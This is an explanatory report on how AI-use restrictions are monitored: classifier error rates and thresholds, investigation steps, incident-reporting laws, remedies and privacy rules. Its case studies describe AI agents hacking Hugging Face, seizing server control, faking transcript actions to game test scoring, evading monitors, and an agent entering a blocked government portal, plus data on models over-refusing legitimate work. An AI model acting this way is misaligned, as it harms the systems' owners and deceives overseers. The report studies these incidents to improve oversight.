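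Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin much larger for Fable than for earlier models. After researchers at Amazon reported a way round the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

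Changing a threshold trades one kind of error for the other, but a better classifier can reduce false alarms without missing more violations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an attempt to do this. Fable had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then described the harmless uses in more detail, retrained the classifier, and found that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no figure for misses before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier misses more of them.

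System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, often only compare a model with earlier ones. On one set of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that the model improves on the company's previous models in both respects. It also says that its hardest test sets consist of cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

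The choice of test questions can change a false positive rate from zero to 100%. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small informal test done soon after launch, put 120 harmless exam questions to Fable. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares several defences and finds more wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, than on more ordinary questions. One defence refused over half of the XSTest prompts when guarding the model Gemma. A hospital and a bank could therefore have very different false alarm rates with the same classifier, so the agency needs to measure its own.

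### Legitimate users who are wrongly blocked

False alarms mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles the prohibited use. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable rejected anything loosely related to cybersecurity, "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

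Whether such a block is an error depends on which requests the company meant to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It classes reading news and analysing logs as benign, so blocking them is a mistake by its own standard. It classes breaking into a client's system with the client's permission as "high-risk dual use", which Fable blocks on purpose until Anthropic can better verify who is asking. A security tester would consider that block wrong, but Anthropic wouldn't count it as a false positive.

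Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused or watered down 12.2% of them. The rate was 43.8% for requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% for those about analysing malicious software. It was also higher for requests that mentioned the student's authorisation (21.8%) than for those that didn't (11.6%). When the same requests were resubmitted without the mention, the rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the difference was not simply due to riskier requests.

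Current models may respond differently, but a model still can't verify a typed claim of authority.

Models also refuse harmless biology tasks. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in matched groups of three. Each group repeated the same task with a protein from the human body, one from a dangerous germ, and one from a source under the strictest controls, such as a toxin. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the tasks with harmless human proteins, GPT-5.5 57.9% and Grok 4.20 3.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9%. Both Claude versions refused every task with the most tightly controlled proteins, so the newer one blocked more harmless research without catching anything extra in that category.

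Weidener and colleagues rank the models by the share of the most dangerous tasks they refused minus the share of harmless tasks they refused. Grok scored highest, at 0.787, although the dangerous tasks also had a research purpose and refusing them wasn't always right. This measure works for comparing models, but it ignores the base rate. The agency's classifier would get an excellent score of 0.94 (0.95 − 0.01) even though 99% of its alarms were false.

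### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers make mistakes too, and the low base rate magnifies their effect. If people read all 10,094 of the classifier's alarms and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent ones, they will report about 100 permitted requests as violations, more than the 95 real violations among the alarms.

Simple percentages make agreement between reviewers look better than it is. Two people who each flagged 1% of requests at random would agree on 98% of them, because both would pass nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

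κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that works for more than two judges and can treat a small disagreement as less serious than a large one.

Weidener and colleagues had three language models from different companies judge whether each answer was a refusal, and of what kind. The models' average agreement (alpha) was 0.887. All three chose different labels in only 2% of cases, and nearly all of those disagreements were about the kind of refusal. A simple search for refusal phrases matched the models' yes-or-no verdict in 146 of 150 cases (kappa 0.941).

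These figures show that software can recognise a refusal consistently. Deciding whether a caseworker broke a contract is harder, because it depends on definitions and on facts outside the text. All three judges were language models, which may share misunderstandings that a person would notice.

The agency can measure agreement on its own restriction by having two reviewers and a language model judge the same 300 requests, with neither reviewer seeing the other's verdicts. About half of the requests should be ones that triggered alarms, because a purely random set would contain almost no violations to disagree about. If the two reviewers often disagree, the definition of a profile is probably too vague, and the agency and the supplier should rewrite it before they blame the software.

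### Estimating the violations nobody found

The agency can measure its false alarms by reviewing the flagged requests, but to find missed violations it has to search the unflagged ones. If the classifier misses 5 violations among about 990,000 unflagged requests, reviewers would have to read 45% of those requests, or about 446,000, for a 95% chance of finding even one violation. That would take 7,400 hours.

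Even a careful review sometimes doesn't settle whether a flagged case is a violation. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, but could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm or were doing legitimate science. Without knowing which cases are violations, nobody can calculate the precision of the alarms or the number of violations they missed.

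A fall in alarms is just as ambiguous. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI's other tests also suggest Astra behaves better. But the company found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, which the monitors read, so some of the fall could come from misbehaviour they no longer catch.

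Planted test requests avoid this problem because the overseer knows the right answer in advance, but a small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the monitoring flags all 20 planted violations, the supplier can say with 95% confidence only that the monitoring catches at least 86% of such requests (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). If it flags 95 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 89% and 98%.

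The tests must also differ from one another. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse and submitted each one five times. Seven models, including Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused every time. Repeating a prompt shows whether a model is consistent but reveals little about how it handles other prompts, so this is closer to 15 tests than to 75. Fifteen successes out of 15 support only the claim that the catch rate is at least about 82%.

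Some of the planted requests should come from someone trying to avoid detection. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. A caseworker who knows the rules may likewise use a neighbour's file number instead of the neighbour's name. Testers should report the catch rate for these requests separately, because averaging it with the rate for clumsy ones would hide the monitor's weakness against evasion.

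An overseer can also test safeguards by replaying a known violation. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that the ones on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. A replay uses a real violation, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often the safeguards miss violations. If the developers have adjusted the safeguards since the incident, a successful replay may show only that they prepared for that particular violation.

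### Choosing the threshold

With planted requests and a sample of permitted ones, the agency can estimate how many true and false alarms each threshold would produce. It then needs to put a cost on each kind of error. If a missed violation costs M and a false alarm costs F, flagging a request is worthwhile when its probability p of being a violation satisfies

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

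Suppose the agency and the supplier estimate that a missed profile costs $5,000 in harm to the person profiled and damage to trust in the agency. They estimate that a false alarm costs $20, for 15 minutes of a reviewer's time and a few minutes of the caseworker's. An alarm is then worth raising if the chance of a violation is more than 0.4%, or about one in 250.

The agency keeps the classifier as it is and considers three thresholds for the language model that checks the classifier's alarms. The last row is for the classifier alone.

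| Setting | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Violations among the alarms added since the row above | Monthly cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 66 | 40 | 34 | – | $170,800 |
| Medium | 86 | 200 | 14 | 20 of 180 (11%) | $74,000 |
| Loose | 93 | 1,000 | 7 | 7 of 807 (0.9%) | $55,000 |
| No language model | 95 | 9,999 | 5 | 2 of 9,001 (0.02%) | $225,000 |

The loose setting costs the least, even though more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Of the alarms it adds to those from the medium setting, 0.9% are violations, above the 0.4% minimum. Removing the language model would also add alarms, but only 0.02% of them would be violations, far below the minimum.

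The agency also needs enough reviewers. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the loose setting's 1,093 alarms takes 273 hours a month, but one full-time reviewer has about 150. The error costs already include the time spent on false alarms, so hiring a second reviewer is worthwhile. Until then, the agency could use the medium setting, which takes about 71 hours, and spend the reviewer's remaining time on a random sample of the 807 extra alarms. The reviewer could read about 310 and would find about three more violations. The agency could also use the sample to check the estimate of seven.

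An organisation that can't quantify the harm from its errors can start by deciding how many false alarms it can handle, then set the threshold to produce about that number. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar when they set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One of these classifiers refused only 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic, so a threshold chosen on another source's data needs adjusting after a few weeks of use.

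The best setting changes if an alarm also blocks the answer. A false alarm then stops a caseworker from doing her job, and if that raised the cost of each false alarm to $100, the medium setting would be cheaper than the loose one. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable, disrupts the user's work less than a refusal, which makes a lower threshold easier to justify. Anthropic also argues that a single miss in biology could be catastrophic. A very large M justifies many false alarms, but the argument depends on the estimate of M, which outsiders can't check.

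Users who can see each alarm can find the threshold by trying different wordings. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic gave this as a reason for hiding Fable's safeguards against using the model to develop other advanced models. Hidden safeguards could be narrower and raise few false alarms, because users couldn't probe them. The company later called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to show users every time it flagged a request.

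At the welfare agency, the choice between the loose and medium settings depends heavily on M. If a missed profile costs less than about $2,300, the medium setting is cheaper. An agency that chose M alone would be tempted to set it low, because the agency pays for false alarms while the people profiled suffer most of the harm from a miss. The contract could instead require the monitoring to catch at least 90% of planted violations, which probably only the loose setting of the three would do.

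The choice also depends on the base rate, which nobody at the agency knows. If there were 10 violations a month instead of 100, the loose setting would add 800 false alarms and catch less than one more violation, so the medium setting would be better. The agency should therefore recalculate the table every few months from the violations that reviewers confirm and the share of planted tests that the monitoring catches.

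## Investigating an alarm and acting on it

With the loose setting, the welfare agency's monitoring raises 1,093 alarms a month, about 1,000 of them false, so an investigator who opens one can't assume that anyone broke the contract. Suppose a caseworker's account asked for the address, debts and relatives of a landlord who has no open case. The investigation would go as follows:

1. Preserve the record. The investigator stops the scheduled deletion of the relevant entries, copies them along with the case register as it stood that day, and sends the copy's hash to the supplier. The copy should include everyone's searches for the landlord and several months of searches from the account.
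2. Establish whether the event happened as logged. The entries should match the signed roots, the supplier's count of requests and the list of files that the database released.
3. Identify the person or system responsible. A colleague may have borrowed the login, as a federal agent did with the Palos Heights detective's password. If an AI agent ran the search, the investigator traces it back to the instruction that started it.
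4. Hear the caseworker and the agency. Both see the entries and can supply what the log lacks, such as a supervisor's spoken request.
5. Decide in writing, applying the version of the restriction in force on that day. The investigator must be free to conclude that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.
6. Notify the supplier, any regulator entitled to a report and, in most cases, the landlord.
7. Remedy the violation. Besides any sanction, the agency deletes the profile, contacts whoever received it and closes the gap that allowed it.

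Most alarms will end at the second or third step, for example when the reviewer finds an approved exception that the software overlooked.

The investigator copies the evidence before interviewing the caseworker, because a caseworker who knows about the investigation could ask her friend in IT to delete something. If the violation is still going on, the investigator may have to stop it first, but can usually copy the machine's storage before anyone repairs the machine. Similarly, after a serious incident, Article 73 of the EU AI Act bars a provider from investigating by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, until it has informed the authorities.

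### Matching the records of the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies investigated separately, and at first neither knew that the other was looking at the same event.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had already reported it to the police but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how Hugging Face rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 logged events. The safeguards on commercial AI models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own hardware. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and keys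 in the logs from leaving the company.

OpenAI found its side of the evidence after an alert on 19 July, according to its August technical report. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own evidence. Two separately kept logs are very unlikely to share all these details by accident, whereas a single company's log might be faulty.

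OpenAI had received earlier alarms. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to agents that were using an internal software server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents set up a new board the next day.

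The June and July investigators preserved evidence and identified the agents, but the decision that followed was too lenient. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

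This rule is sensible for an internal test, because a pause does little more than delay the company's work. The welfare agency could not apply it to every alarm, because it would interrupt caseworkers about 1,000 times a month over permitted requests. The agency could apply it only to signs that someone is altering the log.

### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI also gave three outsiders access to some of its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report what they learned from two sets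 of records:

- a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents whose part in the attack nobody thought to look for. When the investigators pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI supplied a broader set of transcripts, selected because they mentioned the board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

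| Question | What the investigators found | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere |
| Which models were they? | About 95% were an internal research model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol | A few may have been other models |
| Why did they do it? | Mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat | The AI that summarised the transcripts may have been too charitable |
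| Did they falsify the record? | At least 96 transcripts contained faked actions, all obvious small trials | Subtler fakes might leave no visible trace |

The faked actions are a problem for any investigation that treats an agent's log as fact. In one transcript, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command had run instead. The investigators also thought it possible but unlikely that agents had altered the message board. Agents had administrator access to the machines that ran the board by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy it until the 20th. Copying each message elsewhere as it arrived would have removed most of that doubt.

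Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. It made mistakes that they noticed only later, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

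OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate, and OpenAI set the period they covered, which ended on 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the research model, which the company had locked away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

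Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in the week of the attack, but it doesn't assess whether staff should have stopped the test in June. Most of the public information about that decision comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The welfare agency's contract could provide for both, with a first report after two weeks and the right to continue the investigation after that.

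### Twelve weeks to report the Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal had blocked its access to some information. The agent read public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and messages released on 23 November to reconstruct what happened next.

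| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, early morning (18 June UTC) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff at Services Australia first see the email |
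| 15 September | They confirm the fault, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes it public |

OpenAI took nearly twelve weeks to notify the Australian government of the breach. It apparently didn't notice the breach for almost eight of those weeks, until it searched through billions of agent runs, and it then took another four weeks to send the email. The Australian side also lost time, since nobody read the email for about 36 hours and the portal stayed online for five days. The contract between the welfare agency and its supplier should therefore name a contact who is on duty at all hours, and require a phone call as well as an email.

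Services Australia hadn't detected the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted the investigation to explain why. In September, Services Australia staff were still reading logs to check that the AI agent had done no more than OpenAI said. If the portal had kept its logs for only 30 days, the staff would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

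In October OpenAI admitted its response had been inadequate. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents (ČT24, *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*).

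On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, whose full report it has not published. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents rapidly. The government will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its models. But the recommendation on reporting is only that officials "consider" a deadline, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it creates no duty and sets no start date.

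Companies that report on time may get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A good argument for this is that a company that expects only punishment for what it finds has a reason not to search its own records, which is how OpenAI found the breach. But the protection should depend on a prompt and complete report. Otherwise, a company could wait until a journalist called and still claim it.

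### Reporting deadlines in law

The table compares the deadlines for reporting AI incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, which has applied to developers of the most capable models since January 2026.

| Law | Incident | Latest time for a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
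| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The EU periods are upper limits. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or probably did. If someone died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. It may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later, so an unfinished investigation does not justify a delay. Because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027.

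Both laws cover only severe events. A serious incident under the EU Act involves death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. If an agent read aggregate health statistics, the event would probably not meet either definition.

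A reporting deadline also doesn't shorten the time before discovery. If OpenAI had been under a 15-day limit from 12 August, it would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, but the breach would already have been almost ten weeks old. Shortening the eight weeks before discovery would have required better monitoring.

If the welfare agency were in the EU, data protection law would probably give it a tighter deadline than the AI Act. A caseworker who looks up a neighbour without permission causes a personal data breach under the GDPR. The agency must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the neighbour without undue delay. The contract can also require the agency to tell the supplier about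 every confirmed profile, however minor.

### From a warning to termination

A remedy should stop the violation and make another less likely, without punishing people who had no part in it. At the welfare agency, the options range from issuing a warning to ending the contract.

| Remedy | When it would fit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A caseworker misunderstood the rule | It relies on her to change |
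| Narrower access, such as a block on searches for people without an open case | Several caseworkers make the same mistake | It also stops searches that a supervisor would have approved |
| Suspension of one account | There is strong evidence of a deliberate search | It hits the wrong person if someone borrowed the login |
| Suspension of the whole tool | Managers ordered profiles, or someone is altering the log | Claimants wait longer for decisions |
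| Termination of the contract | Serious violations continue after a suspension, or the agency obstructs the investigation | The agency can move to a supplier that checks less |

The choice depends heavily on the third step of the investigation. If a manager told five caseworkers to look up a landlord, suspending the caseworkers would punish people who followed instructions and leave the manager free to ask others. Suspending the whole tool because one caseworker looked up her neighbour would mainly hurt claimants.

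A supplier or host can also stop part of a service, as Microsoft did when it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI subscriptions. A court can instead impose a daily fine, as in the Amsterdam order against X.AI, to put pressure on the company without switching anything off.

### When cutting off a system does harm

People may already depend on a system when its operator breaks a rule. A Pentagon official raised this objection about military operations, where suddenly losing an AI tool could put lives at risk. The welfare agency faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suspending its system for a week would affect about 250,000 requests. If each took three minutes longer by hand, caseworkers would need an extra 12,500 hours, costing $750,000 at $60 an hour. The suspension would prevent about 25 forbidden profiles, or $125,000 of harm at $5,000 each.

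On these figures, suspending the tool to stop ordinary violations would be a mistake. Blocking searches for people without an open case would prevent most of the same harm and let nearly all the work continue. A graded response is the best answer to the objection where the operator can separate the forbidden use from the rest. This is harder where one function serves both permitted and forbidden uses, because the same model can summarise intelligence for lawful and unlawful operations.

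Notice periods help when the operator needs time to arrange a replacement. With 30 days' notice, the welfare agency could sign with another supplier or train staff to search the files by hand. But a dishonest manager could use that time to compile more profiles and delete evidence. The supplier should therefore preserve the record before it gives notice, and the forbidden function should stop at once even if the rest of the tool keeps running.

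The parties can also agree in advance on exceptions for work that must not stop halfway. The welfare agency might keep the tool for emergency payments, with every request logged and reviewed. A military contract might let the system finish an operation already under way but bar it from new ones. But if the department alone decides what counts as an operation and when it is over, it can postpone a suspension indefinitely. The contract could set a maximum length and have someone outside the chain of command, with the necessary clearance, approve any extension.

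Such terms answer much of the Pentagon official's objection. It remains a strong argument against letting a supplier switch off a military system without warning, but it doesn't justify a contract under which no violation can ever lead to suspension. A customer that can't manage for a day without one company's model is also vulnerable to technical failures. Regular exercises without the system would prepare the customer for either a suspension or a failure.

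### Appeals for suspended users

If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the agency's 1,000 monthly false alarms, they will count about ten permitted requests a month as violations, alongside up to 93 real ones. Roughly one in ten confirmed violations would be a mistake, and a caseworker could lose her access or her job because of it.

To appeal, an employee needs to know which log entries the decision relies on and which rule she is said to have broken. An accusation of "suspicious activity" is too vague for her to answer. If she can see the entries, she might show that she was on leave that day, or that a supervisor had asked for the search. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal and be able to look at the original records as well as the investigator's summary.

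The EU's Digital Services Act has comparable rules for online platforms. A user whose account is suspended has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform must not let software alone decide the complaint. Those rules don't cover a tool an employer provides to its staff, but the agency could adopt them in its contract with a short deadline for the answer, such as five working days.

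Until then, the agency can often limit the caseworker's access instead of removing it. She could keep working on the cases assigned to her while a supervisor approves any other search. This takes some of the supervisor's time, but it avoids suspending someone for a week over a mistake. Full suspension before the appeal makes sense if she could still harm someone or tamper with evidence.

If she wins her appeal, the agency should restore her access, tell everyone who heard about the accusation, and add a correction to the log. It shouldn't delete the original entries, because deletion would break the hashes and remove evidence of the reviewers' mistake. It should also find out what misled the reviewers. If three caseworkers win appeals over searches for claimants' landlords, the rule probably needs an exception for checking rent.

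The number of successful appeals will understate the number of mistakes, because some people accept a warning to avoid trouble. The agency can correct for this by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of the confirmed violations that nobody appealed.

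## Consent, privacy and secrecy

Everyone who reads the welfare agency's log, from the first reviewer to the person who hears an appeal, learns private information about the people recorded in it. Most of those people did not agree to this, although the agency did when it signed the supplier's contract.

### Whose agreement counts

| Party | What it has agreed to | What the log reveals about it |
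|---|---|---|
| The agency | The licence, including the supplier's right to check compliance | How it handles its cases |
| Caseworkers | An employment contract that may not mention the tool | Every search they make, including mistakes |
| Claimants | An application for benefits that they could hardly avoid making | Income, debts, illnesses and family |
| Others in the files, such as a claimant's landlord | Nothing | Whatever claimants and officials have written about them |

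The agency can sign to waive its own secrecy, but it cannot waive a landlord's privacy. Canada's privacy commissioner applied similar reasoning to Grok in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Who Is Responsible When AI Is Misused?*, X and X.AI argued that users were responsible for the sexualised images they requested. The commissioner replied that the companies needed express consent from the person depicted, whoever had typed the prompt. That decision concerned deepfakes, but a caseworker who types a landlord's name into a logged prompt likewise has no authority to consent for him.

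Monitoring usually needs a legal justification other than consent. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people can refuse it freely and withdraw it later. Neither a caseworker asked by her employer nor a claimant asked by the agency that pays his rent can easily refuse. If caseworkers could refuse, one who looks up her neighbours could avoid being monitored.

### What the GDPR requires instead

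Consent is one of six grounds the GDPR lists for processing personal data. Another covers processing necessary for a contract, but only if the person whose data is processed is a party to that contract. Neither caseworkers nor claimants are parties to the licence. A third covers legal obligations, but only those under EU or national law, so a promise to a supplier doesn't qualify.

The agency's best legal ground is its public task, because keeping officials out of files they have no reason to open is part of administering benefits properly. If the supplier reads the log for its own purposes, it needs its own ground. As a private company, it can rely on a legitimate interest in enforcing its licence, unless the interests of the people recorded in the log outweigh it. The supplier would find it hard to justify reading claimants' medical details, for which the GDPR sets extra conditions, just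 to find out whether the agency compiles profiles.

*Purpose limitation* means that the agency must decide why it keeps the log and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, considers it misuse, for example, when an employer uses security logs to count working hours. EU law on police data requires police to log who consulted a record, when and why, and allows them to use these logs only for checking lawfulness, self-monitoring, security and criminal proceedings.

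*Data minimisation* means recording no more than the purpose requires. The welfare agency already does some of this if it logs each file's number and version instead of a copy. But it can't leave out the case number or the identity of the person searched for, because without them nobody could detect a forbidden profile.

People whose data is in the files also have a right to see some of the log. In *Pankki S* (2023), a Finnish bank customer wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not to the employees' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. Anna Visser could therefore ask the agency when and why its staff had opened her file. If she had no open case on one of those dates, the answer might reveal a search that the classifier had missed.

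### Monitoring employees

European law allows employers to monitor their staff but limits how they do it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had recorded an engineer's messages on a work account, including some to his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him for using the account privately. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had not protected his privacy, because its courts had failed to check whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method.

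The welfare agency should therefore tell caseworkers in advance that the tool records every search, who may read the record and what the consequences might be. It doesn't have to reveal the threshold or which requests are planted tests. In Germany, a company also needs its works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees. US employers generally have more freedom to monitor staff on their own systems, although New York State requires private employers to give written notice.

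The monitoring software may itself fall under the EU AI Act. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, which could include the language model that judges caseworkers' conversations. From December 2027, the agency might then have to keep logs of its monitor as well.

### Privilege, trade secrets and classified information

A lawyer who uses an AI tool to prepare a defence may put the client's confidences into the prompts. Professional privilege protects these confidences for the client's benefit, and showing logs of those prompts to an outsider could weaken that protection. A US federal judge can order that disclosure in a lawsuit doesn't waive the privilege, but no judge oversees a supplier's routine audit. A law firm could instead have an independent lawyer, bound by the same confidentiality, read the flagged entries and tell the supplier only whether there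 was a breach, though the supplier would have to accept that finding without seeing the evidence.

A trade secret loses its legal protection if its owner doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A manufacturer that lets a supplier examine its engineers' prompts should limit by contract who may read them and for what purpose, especially if the supplier might sell a competing product.

A log of classified requests is normally classified too, so a reviewer needs a security clearance and a reason to see that particular material. Under US rules, unclassified entries can become classified when someone compiles them, so even a summary may be classified. If one of OpenAI's cleared employees found a breach of the contract with the Department of War, she might not be allowed to describe it to the company's board. The contract could let her report only the clause number and the number of suspected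 breaches, although the department might decide that these were classified too.

### A duty to keep and a duty to delete

The GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and people can ask for its erasure. But the EU AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. The GDPR resolves part of this conflict, because the right to erasure doesn't apply where the law requires someone to keep the data or where someone needs it for a legal claim. The contract with the supplier is not such a law, so the agency couldn't keep entries for five years merely because the contract required it.

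In 2021, the CNIL recommended keeping access logs in general for six months to a year, and longer only if an organisation can justify it. A year would have been too short in West Chicago, where a 2026 review of police searches found suspected misuse from late 2024. An agency can reduce this conflict between protecting privacy and detecting misuse by keeping some fields longer than others. It could erase the text of questions and answers after six months, but keep the time, user, file numbers and case status for a year.

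The agency can erase text without damaging a tamper-evident log by keeping the entry's hash in the Merkle tree. But the hash can sometimes be used to recover the text. If the erased field was a seven-digit file number, anyone with an ordinary computer could hash all 10 million possibilities within seconds and see which one matched. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and erase that number along with the text.

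### The New York Times and ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

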